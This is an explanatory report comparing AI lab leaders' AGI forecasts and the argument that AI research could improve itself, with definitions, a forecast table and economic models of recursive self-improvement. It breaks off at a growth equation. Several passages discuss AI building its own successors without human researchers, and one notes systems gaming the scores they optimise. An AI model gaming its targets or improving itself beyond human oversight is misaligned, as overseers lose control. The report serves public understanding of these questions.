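# Will AI Research Accelerate Itself? The Disagreement Among AI Lab Leaders over AGI Timelines

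## The disagreement as stated at Davos in January 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the whole range of cognitive abilities. Several companies are trying to build it, and their leaders disagree about when it will arrive. Much of that disagreement is about whether AI models will soon do enough AI research to speed up their own development.

Two of those leaders, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, discussed the question on 20 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. Amodei, who previously worked at OpenAI, is the co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Hassabis, a neuroscientist by training and a Nobel laureate, is the chief executive of Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, moderated the half-hour session,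 titled "The Day After AGI". The World Economic Forum produced its transcript with speech recognition software and warns that it may contain errors, but a second transcript, in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), matches it in substance on everything the two men said about AI improving itself.

Minton Beddoes began with the dates both men had given in Paris a year earlier. Amodei had predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model would do everything a human can do, at the level of a Nobel laureate, across many fields. Hassabis had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade. At Davos both more or less stood by these predictions. Amodei did not expect his date to be far off, and later in the session he spoke of one to two years, maybe a little longer. Hassabis said he was on the same kind of timeline, though he also mentioned five to ten years,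 which is slightly later than his Paris estimate. Their reasons are more informative than the dates, and understanding them requires some knowledge of how a company builds a model.

### How companies build a frontier model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. These models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, or "weight", expressed as a number. A training algorithm feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights to gradually reduce its mistakes, so programmers do not write the rules the network follows.

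The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development in stages. Staff first collect and clean the training data. In pretraining, the model then learns broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the resulting base model further for specific uses. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human raters can judge the outputs, or an automatic check can do so for mathematics and code, where answers are either right or wrong. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

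All of this uses compute, or computing power, meaning the chips and the software and infrastructure that run them. Labs need compute for big training runs, serving customers, and trying out ideas.

Most of the work between one model and the next is trying out ideas. Suppose a researcher suspects that the training data contain too many near-copies of the same web pages. She writes a program to find and remove them, trains one small model on the old data and another on the new, watches both runs for signs of failure, and compares the scores. Someone then has to decide whether the gain is real, whether it would hold up in a much larger model, and whether to use the change in the next big run. Writing the program is coding, and comparing the two small models is an experiment. The rest of the work is making decisions, including the initial decision to investigate duplicates.

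Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the work in much the same way, into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and gathering data), running them, and analysing the results. They see room for AI at every stage, but their evidence is uneven. Coding tools have improved a lot and developers use them widely. For ideas, they cite one early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. Staff monitor large training runs using rules of thumb and step in when something goes wrong, and there is little data on how much AI helps with this.

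*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published later in 2026, divides the company's work into engineering and research. By Anthropic's account, Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but people are still better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end.

This work would be done by an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or command line and responding to the results. If someone asked for the duplicate-removing program, a plain chatbot would only display the code, while an agent would also run it and fix it if it crashed.

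### Amodei's loop

Amodei based his forecast on a loop that speeds up model development. In his account, companies make models that are good at coding and AI research, then use them to produce the next generation of models faster.

As evidence, he said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code, but edit what the model writes and do the work around it. He thought models might be six to twelve months away from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from start to finish. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he told a Davos audience models would replace the work of all software developers within a year, which is a stronger claim than he made in this session.

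This is weak support for the loop as a whole. It comes from one company, about its own product, and writing code was only one part of what the researcher with the duplicate web pages had to do. Amodei had proposed a harder test in Paris, based on code and models able to do AI research. In the edited transcript in *Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026), he says that his dates would be on track if, by the end of 2025, the "total factor productivity" of producing AI systems was rising by 50%, or even doubling. (Total factor productivity measures output relative to all inputs combined, which here would include chips as well as researchers.) If the gain turned out much smaller, he would lean more towards thinking that Hassabis might well be right. The Davos session took place three weeks after that deadline, but nobody on stage mentioned the test, and Amodei gave no figure for it.

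Amodei conceded, without prompting, that AI cannot speed up every part of the loop, naming chips, chip manufacturing, and the time it takes to train a model. In the example of the duplicates, an agent might write the filter in minutes, but the two small models still need chips to run on, and the big pretraining run afterwards still takes weeks or months. He therefore gave a range. He could easily see the process taking a few years, found it very hard to see it taking longer, and guessed that it would go faster than people imagine. He did not say how much of the total time these slow parts take up. Faster coding and research would shorten the whole cycle if that share is small, but if it is large, labs would get better software tools and still wait almost as long for the next model.

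Amodei (2026) described the goal more exactly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he previewed on stage and published that same month. By "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI, he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies on the hardware that trained it. He wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further out. The copies matter for the loop because a lab with such a model could run as many AI researchers as its compute allowed.

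### Hassabis's doubts

Hassabis agreed that progress in coding had been remarkable. He thought it was easier to see how AI would automate coding and mathematics, partly because people can verify the output. In much of natural science, researchers may need an experiment to know whether a new chemical compound or a prediction in physics is correct, and experiments take longer.

How much this weakens Amodei's argument depends on whether the loop itself needs slow laboratory experiments, which the two men did not discuss. The loop requires AI that is good at AI research, and that research happens mostly on computers, so slow laboratories need not delay it. They could delay AGI as Hassabis understands it, which has to match humans at chemistry and physics too. His objection applies to the loop only to the extent that AI research has slow, messy questions of its own. It does have some, since a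 lab may not learn whether a technique that helps a small model also helps a very large one until it has trained the large one. Hassabis raised a related question, which he called theoretical, about how far engineering and mathematics alone can go towards solving the natural sciences. Anthropic expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to carry over to other sciences, but Hassabis left the question open at Davos.

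He also doubted whether AI could come up with scientific questions. He argued that forming a question, theory or hypothesis is much harder than solving an existing problem or conjecture, and called it the highest level of scientific creativity. He did not think it impossible for AI, but suspected there were "one or two missing ingredients". In Paris, Gee records, he had given the examples that no existing system could have invented general relativity from what Einstein knew at the time, or a game as beautiful as Go, the board game at which DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the world's leading player. In a separate talk at Davos that week, Kahn reports, he listed what he thought was missing: learning from just a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. That list covers more than creativity, since better memory would help an automated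 programmer as much as an automated scientist.

This doubt applies more directly to Amodei's mechanism than the one about laboratories does, because AI research also depends on somebody choosing the right question. It would matter most if progress in AI came mainly from rare, brilliant ideas. Anthropic disputes this, arguing that such ideas arrive years apart and that most of the progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it.

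Hassabis also counts robotics and other "physical AI" as part of AGI, and he said that once such hardware is part of the loop, it may limit how fast a self-improving system can go. The two men are partly talking about different targets here, since Amodei's powerful AI needs no body and only has to operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The limits Amodei conceded are also physical, but they apply even to a model that only writes software.

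Hassabis also conceded part of the argument, saying that for coding, mathematics and similar areas he could "definitely see that working". Minton Beddoes had asked him whether AI would close the loop, which she saw as the crux of the winner-takes-all idea, or would be a normal technology in which followers can catch up. He answered that he definitely did not expect a normal technology, but he called the full closing of the loop an unknown. He thought it was possible, but said that in some messier domains a lab might need AGI first. This is perhaps his most serious challenge to Amodei. If closing the loop in some domain requires AGI, then the loop cannot be what produces AGI there, and Amodei has the order of events backwards.

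### Two meanings of "closing the loop"

In the World Economic Forum's podcast of the session, before the recording starts, the host, Robin Pomeroy, asks Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the Forum, what "closing the loop" means. Larsen says it means moving from systems that only generate outputs to systems that also take actions, observe the results and adapt their behaviour. That is a fair description of an agent, but it does not fit the debate, because an agent that fixes its own crashing program has closed the loop in Larsen's sense without producing a new model.

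On stage, the phrase meant AI building a better AI, which then helps build the next one. Minton Beddoes asked about models that could "power themselves", and Hassabis wondered whether the self-improvement loop could close without a human in it. The complete form, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human researchers, is called recursive self-improvement. The two meanings are connected, because a model that cannot react to the results of an experiment will not get far in research, but the first can be in place long before the second. Anthropic's timeline of its own work puts autonomous agents under "Today" and closing the loop under "20XX?".

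On stage, the two men used the idea of closing the loop somewhat differently. Amodei focused on how fast the loop closes and how much it accelerates development along the way, while Hassabis's doubts were mostly about whether it can close completely. Both could be right. A lab in which people still pick the research questions and AI does nearly everything else has not closed the loop in Hassabis's sense, but it might still produce new models much faster than it does now. Amodei thought their difference over timelines "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding", which is much less than closing it completely.

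### What both accept

With under a minute left, Minton Beddoes asked what would have changed by the time the three met again, which she hoped would be in a year. Amodei said the biggest thing to watch was AI systems building AI systems. How that went would determine whether powerful AI was a few more years away or whether the world would soon face "wonders and a great emergency". Hassabis agreed, and named other research that could be needed if self-improvement is not enough on its own, including world models (systems that learn to predict what happens next in their surroundings) and continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning after its training has ended).

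They also agreed that slower would be better. When Hassabis suggested that a pace somewhat slower than even his own timeline might help society get this right, Amodei replied that he preferred Hassabis's timelines, and later that he wished they had five to ten years. When Minton Beddoes pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement binding both sides would be very hard to enforce. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and the two of them could work that out. In both transcripts, Minton Beddoes suggests at the very end that everyone should perhaps hope the two of them take a little longer, and Hassabis replies that more time "would be better for the world". Digital Watch's summary attributes those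 words to Amodei.

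## What lab leaders mean by AGI and when they expect it

The dates Amodei and Hassabis gave at Davos refer to different things. Amodei was forecasting powerful AI, and Hassabis was forecasting AGI as he defines it. OpenAI has its own definition of AGI, and its president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

### Three definitions

Amodei gives the longest definition in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeats it in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The model must be more skilled than a Nobel Prize winner, work unsupervised for long periods, and be able to use whatever a person working remotely can use, such as text, video, a mouse and the internet. With these it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all more skilfully than the most capable humans. Millions of copies run at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and can work separately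 or together. A model with all these skills would therefore not meet the definition if it cost too much to run in such numbers.

In an April 2026 interview, *Demis Hassabis: Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, Hassabis defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He chose this bar because the brain is our only proof that general intelligence is possible. His definition also requires consistency. He calls current systems "jagged intelligences" because they do some things very well but fail at elementary ones when someone words the question slightly differently. At Davos, he also included robotics in the definition.

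Amodei's definition requires more skill than Hassabis's but less breadth. To meet it, a model has to beat the best people in the world, while a system that lacked one human ability would fail Hassabis's definition. Hassabis's wording seems to allow ordinary human ability in each area, but he has also proposed an "Einstein test", in which an AI would have to rediscover Einstein's physics, so he evidently expects more than that.

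OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (IT之家, 2026) divides this into two conditions. The system must carry out a fairly complete chain of work by itself, and it must do better than people across most economic activity. The charter definition requires originality or a humanlike range of abilities only where they have economic value. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives a looser OpenAI definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans.

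### A system that cannot run a laboratory

Suppose a system proves famous theorems and writes most of a company's code, but cannot run a laboratory. The part about code is realistic, since Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI was already writing most of the code at major AI companies. Whether such a system is AGI depends partly on why it cannot run the laboratory. It might lack only the physical means to handle equipment, or it might lack the judgment to plan an experiment, notice that a reading looks wrong and decide what to try next.

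Amodei's powerful AI has no body, so a system could meet his definition without hands, but not without judgment. The definition allows some weak spots, because the model only has to be smarter than Nobel laureates in "most" fields. However, directing experiments is among the tasks it must do better than any human.

A system that lacks only hands could still be AGI under the definition Hassabis gave in April, just as a person who loses the use of her hands keeps all her cognitive capabilities. It would not qualify under the definition he gave at Davos, which included physical AI. A system that lacks the judgment to plan experiments fails both definitions, however good it is at mathematics, because human minds can plan experiments.

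OpenAI's charter doesn't settle whether such a system is AGI. Laboratory work, theorem proving and coding are all small parts of the economy, so failing at the first and succeeding at the other two wouldn't decide the matter. The answer depends on how well the system does accounting, sales, teaching and many other jobs, and on whether "economically valuable work" includes manual work. If it does, a system that can't do manual work would struggle to reach "most". Under the looser definition, someone impressed by the theorems could call the system AGI straight away.

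### Brockman's "AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model designed to work directly inside other software. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman told the press briefing he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Constantin quotes a firm version of the claim, "I think we're there," from the *Washington Post*.

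Other remarks from the briefing were more tentative. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in *The New Stack* in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it did under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

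This was a personal judgment, and in these accounts Brockman does not measure Astra against the charter or any other definition. The journalists supplied the definitions that accompany his words. He came closer to giving a reason in a later interview with the venture capital firm a16z, where, IT之家 reports, he pointed to the ability of models like Astra to carry out long tasks on their own and operate a computer. That supports the "highly autonomous" part of the charter definition, but it does not establish that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Fried lists some of OpenAI's own examples, including formatting a contract, laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return, but adds that it remains to be seen how well Astra can do such advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors.

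OpenAI's leaders gave differing accounts of AGI. Three days after the release, the Chinese business site 钛媒体 reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* that OpenAI executives considered themselves 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. This seems to conflict with "we're there" unless they meant something different by AGI. A few days before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026). That source is a personal blog with an author page labelled "hermes-bot", so the quotations may not be exact.

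### Medians, ranges and earliest dates

Even with a fixed definition, two forecasts can differ because forecasters report different parts of their uncertainty. Suppose that in early 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and a 90% chance by the end of 2040. She could truthfully say that AGI may come as early as 2027, give her median of 2030, or give a range of two to fifteen years. These would look like three competing forecasts, although they all come from the same estimate.

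An "as early as" date is very hard to prove wrong, because it only means that AGI could arrive by then. A median is more informative. A range is hard to interpret unless the speaker says how likely AGI is to arrive within it.

Amodei often gives the early end of his range. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, for example, he saw a "decent chance" that powerful AI would arrive within one to two years and a "very strong chance" that it would arrive in the next few years. If "decent" means somewhat less than even odds, his median was probably around 2028 or 2029, though he did not state one there.

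In Paris, Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, which makes the end of 2030 his median. He more or less stood by that estimate at Davos, but he also mentioned five to ten years, which means 2031 to early 2036. The 50% estimate puts half of the probability before that period begins, so he could not have been confident that AGI would arrive within it. He may have been describing the later half of his expectations, or just speaking loosely.

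His estimates span a wide range because he is unsure whether today's approach can reach AGI without new breakthroughs. In the April interview, he put the odds at roughly even. If no breakthroughs are needed, AGI could come fairly soon; otherwise, the date depends on when somebody makes them.

### The forecasts in calendar years

The date implied by "two to three years" depends on when the forecast was made, so forecasts have to be converted to calendar dates before they can be compared. Amodei's have stayed close to 2027 since the beginning of 2025. At Davos in January 2025, as Kanchwala (2026) records in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, he thought AI would need two to three years to become "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". A year later he said one to two years, maybe a little longer, which is nearly the same date. In *Policy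 on the AI Exponential* he thought powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the observed pattern of models improving as compute grows, held for "only a year or two longer", which would mean 2027 or 2028.

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is a small exception. In January 2026 he presented "1–2 years away" as something he had already written there. Counted from 2024, that range ends in 2026, so his earliest date has slipped by a year or more.

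By autumn, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, and he hoped that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described AI as surpassing people "in domain after domain" and proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If governments adopted his proposals and powerful AI arrived later than he had forecast, the delay would not necessarily mean he had misjudged the technology.

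Hassabis's dates have moved much more. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI could still be five to ten years away, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). In April he saw "a very good chance of it being within the next five years". At Stanford, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said AGI was only a few years away. The automated transcript gives his date as "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year", which almost certainly means 2030. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, in *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), reported this as "three to five years", plus or minus one.

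Hassabis apparently used the phrase "three to five years" elsewhere in 2026, since Kanchwala takes it from the *Wall Street Journal* profile that carried his October forecast of two to three years. She also notes that other outlets cite longer timelines from Davos and from a February summit in India. The AI Corner newsletter's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* summarised his forecast in a Semafor interview as two to five years.

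In 2023, Hassabis expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" (Fortune, 2023), but he was not necessarily describing AGI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him and is now its chief scientist, wrote blog posts around 2010 that extrapolated compute and algorithmic progress. Hassabis recalls that they predicted AGI would take about twenty years.

*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a roundup on a Chinese platform for user-uploaded articles, collects statements from outside the three labs. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, answered "now" when a podcast host asked how many years away AGI was. He then said there was zero chance that thousands of agents could build a company like Nvidia by themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave an estimate of five to ten years for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human level, rather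 than for AGI. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, said he did not know when AGI would come and that today's benchmarks could not show whether it had.

| Date | Speaker | Wording | Calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Legg | About 20 years, as Hassabis recalls | Around 2030 | April 2026 interview |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" | Mid to late 2020s, perhaps not AGI | Fortune |
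| 2024 | Amodei | "as little as 1–2 years away", in his 2026 restatement | About 2026 at the earliest | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* |
| January 2025, Davos | Amodei | "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", in two to three years | 2027 to early 2028 | Kanchwala |
| 2025, Paris | Amodei | Nobel level across many fields by 2026 or 2027 | 2026–2027 | World Economic Forum transcript |
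| 2025, Paris | Hassabis | 50% by the end of the decade | Median about 2030 | World Economic Forum transcript |
| December 2025 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 | 24matins |
| January 2026, Davos | Amodei | One to two years, maybe a little longer | 2027–2028, maybe slightly later | World Economic Forum transcript |
| January 2026, Davos | Hassabis | Same kind of timeline as in Paris; also five to ten years | Median about 2030; also 2031 to early 2036 | World Economic Forum transcript |
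| January 2026 | Amodei | "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further out | 2027–2028 at the earliest | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* |
| April 2026 | Hassabis | "a very good chance of it being within the next five years" | By April 2031 | April 2026 interview |
| Published June 2026 | Hassabis | 2030, "plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 | McDowell |
| 2026, before October | Hassabis | Three to five years | 2029–2031 | Kanchwala |
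| Mid-2026 | Amodei | Likely if scaling laws hold "only a year or two longer" | 2027–2028, conditional | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* |
| Mid-2026 | Hassabis | Two to five years, in a newsletter's summary | 2028–2031 | The AI Corner |
| 3 September 2026 | Brockman | "I think we're there." | Already here | Constantin |
| Reported 6 September 2026 | OpenAI executives | Internal AGI system by the end of the year | By 31 December 2026 | 钛媒体 |
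| 6 September 2026 | Huang | "Now" | Already here | 程 |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Wants "an extra year or two" before critical capability | A length of delay, not a date | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 24 September 2026 | Hinton | Superintelligence may take five to ten years | 2031–2036 | 程 |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

### Why Hassabis moved

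The size of Hassabis's revision depends on which earlier forecast it is measured from. The middle of his range moved from mid-2033 in December 2025 to spring 2029 in October 2026, a shift of about four years. Measured from the median he gave in Paris, the shift is between one and two years.

The change from "three to five" to "two to three" years is smaller than it sounds, because some of it is time passing. If he gave the first estimate in April, it meant April 2029 to April 2031. The start of that range has since moved six months earlier and the end a year and a half earlier, so he has mostly dropped the later dates.

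He also did not always say that he had changed his mind. When the interviewer in April asked whether his estimate had changed, he answered "Not really" and said that he and Legg were pretty much on track with their original estimate of twenty years. But in October he said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

The accounts of the October interview do not quote him giving a reason for the new date. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) describes his hopes for physics and medicine at some length but offers no explanation. 24matins credits progress in agents, and 澎湃新闻 points to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he also runs, but neither quotes him in support. The company would be odd evidence for a shorter timeline, since its drug candidates had not yet entered human trials.

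He had given reasons for his growing confidence at Stanford some months earlier. According to McDowell's transcript, he said that agents and tool use had become "genuinely useful in people's workflows" that year, and that several things he had thought were further out were now coming together. These may well be the reasons for the October revision too, but his estimate was still about 2030 when he gave them.

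He also acknowledged using a more urgent tone to make governments, economists and the public take AGI seriously, according to 24matins. He told the Stanford audience that society "needs to hear that" because there is not long to prepare. Wanting to warn people does not make his forecast insincere, and in the same conversation he criticised some of his peers for being "way too certain". But it could affect which part of his uncertainty he reports, because a shorter range makes a better warning.

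### How much of the gap is definition

The gap between the two men's forecasts at Davos was roughly two years if one compares their probable medians, and longer if one uses Hassabis's five to ten years. Robotics could account for some of this gap. A model might match every human cognitive ability in 2028, but by Hassabis's Davos definition it would not be AGI until there was also a good enough robot body, which could take years longer.

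Apart from robotics, differences in definition explain little of the gap between Amodei's and Hassabis's dates. Amodei's target is in most respects harder, since it requires better than Nobel-level skill and millions of fast copies. A model smarter than a Nobel laureate in biology would presumably also be able to form a new hypothesis, the ability Hassabis thought was missing. Amodei still gave the earlier date, so most of the gap must come from how fast the two men expected AI to improve.

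The same goes for the narrowing of the gap since then. Kanchwala reports that in October Hassabis still defined AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities, so he did not arrive at 2028 or 2029 by loosening his definition. The midpoint of his most recent range is now a little over a year later than the midpoint of Amodei's. We would need Amodei's date for AGI as Hassabis defines it, and Hassabis's date for powerful AI as Amodei defines it, to tell how much of that difference comes from their definitions.

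Much of the disagreement between Brockman and Hassabis, by contrast, is about what counts as AGI. Within seven weeks of each other, Brockman said that AGI had arrived and Hassabis said that it was two to three years away. They may also rate today's models differently, but the expected speed of progress cannot explain the whole gap, because Brockman was not making a prediction. Hassabis would not call a system AGI if it still failed at elementary things, while Brockman was content to let users decide.

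## The argument that AI research could accelerate itself

The idea behind Amodei's loop dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

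*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes an early attempt to quantify this acceleration. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI did the work of making computers faster. If speeds first double in two years, the AI researchers then also think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, when the calculated speed becomes infinite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts that he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the process could lead to an intelligence explosion, while critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet expected diminishing returns or more fundamental limits to prevent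 one.

Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a machine that can design better machines may not set off an intelligence explosion. Each improvement could be harder to find than the last, or something else, such as the supply of chips, could hold up progress.

The labs' current version of the argument starts with models that take over more and more of the work, rather than with an ultraintelligent machine, as Good's did. Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the development while people still set the direction, or AI builds its own successors. It considers the second most likely on current evidence. Jack Clark, who co-wrote that account, goes further in his newsletter, Import AI. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he estimates at least a 60%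 chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and calls this a "reluctant view".

The argument has four premises:

1. AI can do most of the work of AI research.
2. That work is a main cause of AI progress.
3. Better models do the work better or more cheaply.
4. New ideas do not get harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve.

### Doing the work

Even if AI did most of the work of research, the part left to people would limit how much AI could speed it up. Suppose AI did nine tenths of every project instantly and people did the rest. People could then spend all their time on the last tenth and finish ten times as many projects as before, but no more than that, however good AI became at its share. That tenth may include choosing what to investigate, which Hassabis thinks is the part AI is worst at.

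Anthropic replies that each researcher would steer far more research than before if they spent most of their time setting directions, which is a few per cent of the work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a different reply. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he explains why he now expects superintelligence by 2030, when earlier that year he thought it was probably most of a decade away. His main reason is the run of AI results in mathematics, including a Millennium Prize problem that an OpenAI model solved in 88 hours. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who observes that there is very little evidence so far of AI asking powerful new mathematical questions, but Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to them. A lab mostly wants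 to know which training recipe produces a better model, so it would benefit greatly from a system that worked through thousands of small questions of that kind.

Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have appeared two years before it did, in 2017, because other researchers had already seen that its central idea was useful. If Douglas is right, even some big breakthroughs come from persistence and from connecting existing ideas.

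All this depends on whether the lab can tell which recipe is better. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel responds to Cindy Wu's criticism that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into scores that a system can improve without gaming them. He replies that pretraining already has such a score, namely how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He also suggests broader tests, such as how fast a model learns to play an unfamiliar video game well, or whether a model trained only on text up to 1700 could work out general relativity.

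The prediction score is a good answer for pretraining. The other tests are less convincing, because a lab could hardly use the rediscovery of general relativity to choose between two slightly different training recipes. A system could still game a score, which was part of Wu's point.

### What causes progress

Much AI progress comes from buying more chips, which research cannot directly replace. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software. They count everything other than compute as software, including algorithms, data and the training that follows pretraining. On that assumption, if compute stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its present pace.

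Half is still a lot. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the compute needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019, when OpenAI released it, and 2026. Software improvements also feed back into research the fastest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that a lab can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually have to wait years for factories and construction.

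A harder objection is that better software may depend on something AI researchers cannot supply, possibly data or compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill (2025) write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that they might think an explosion less likely if most software progress turned out to come from better data.

Patel paid for a study of this question by Jerry Han, a Princeton student. It compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But Patel draws the opposite conclusion from the one Ho and Whitfill anticipated, because the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data. Both are jobs for machine learning researchers, like the one with the duplicate web pages, and need no expertise in any other subject, so an automated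 researcher could presumably do them too.

This is a good reply, but the study looked at public pretraining datasets. Later stages of training may depend more on people with expertise that machine learning researchers lack.

### Better researchers, or only more of them

A software improvement can let a lab run more copies of a model on the same chips, or it can make the model able to do things it couldn't do before. Most mathematical models of the loop treat the two as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026) shows the problem with this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly point out that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably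 have little effect on the world.

In Tadepalli's model, acceleration can sustain itself on fixed compute only if models both become more capable and need less compute to run. If they only need less compute, more copies can work on the tasks AI can already do, but progress still depends on people finishing the rest. If they only become more capable, the same chips have to cover more kinds of task, with less compute for each.

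Models could also get better at AI research and not much else. Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. If only narrow capabilities improved, the loop could run for years without producing AGI as Hassabis defines it.

Patel replies that advances in learning methods tend to spread to other areas. Researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also worked well for generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, then found them useful in many other areas. A reader called Jim challenged this view, asking whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI, because Jim did and had seen nothing of the kind. Patel largely accepts Jim's observation, saying that current models are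 worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 cannot edit his videos. But he adds that GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything, and he expects automated research to produce another improvement of that size.

### Harder ideas

Researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first, so each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

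The usual reply is that AI researchers would be improving too. If they improved faster than ideas got harder to find, they might still find each new idea sooner than the last. Writing the two effects as an equation helps show what this requires.

### A model of the loop

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Here, A stands for software efficiency, meaning how much research work a lab can get from a fixed amount of compute, and R stands for research effort. With suitable units, the growth rate of A is

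(dA/dt)/A = R^λ · A^(−β)

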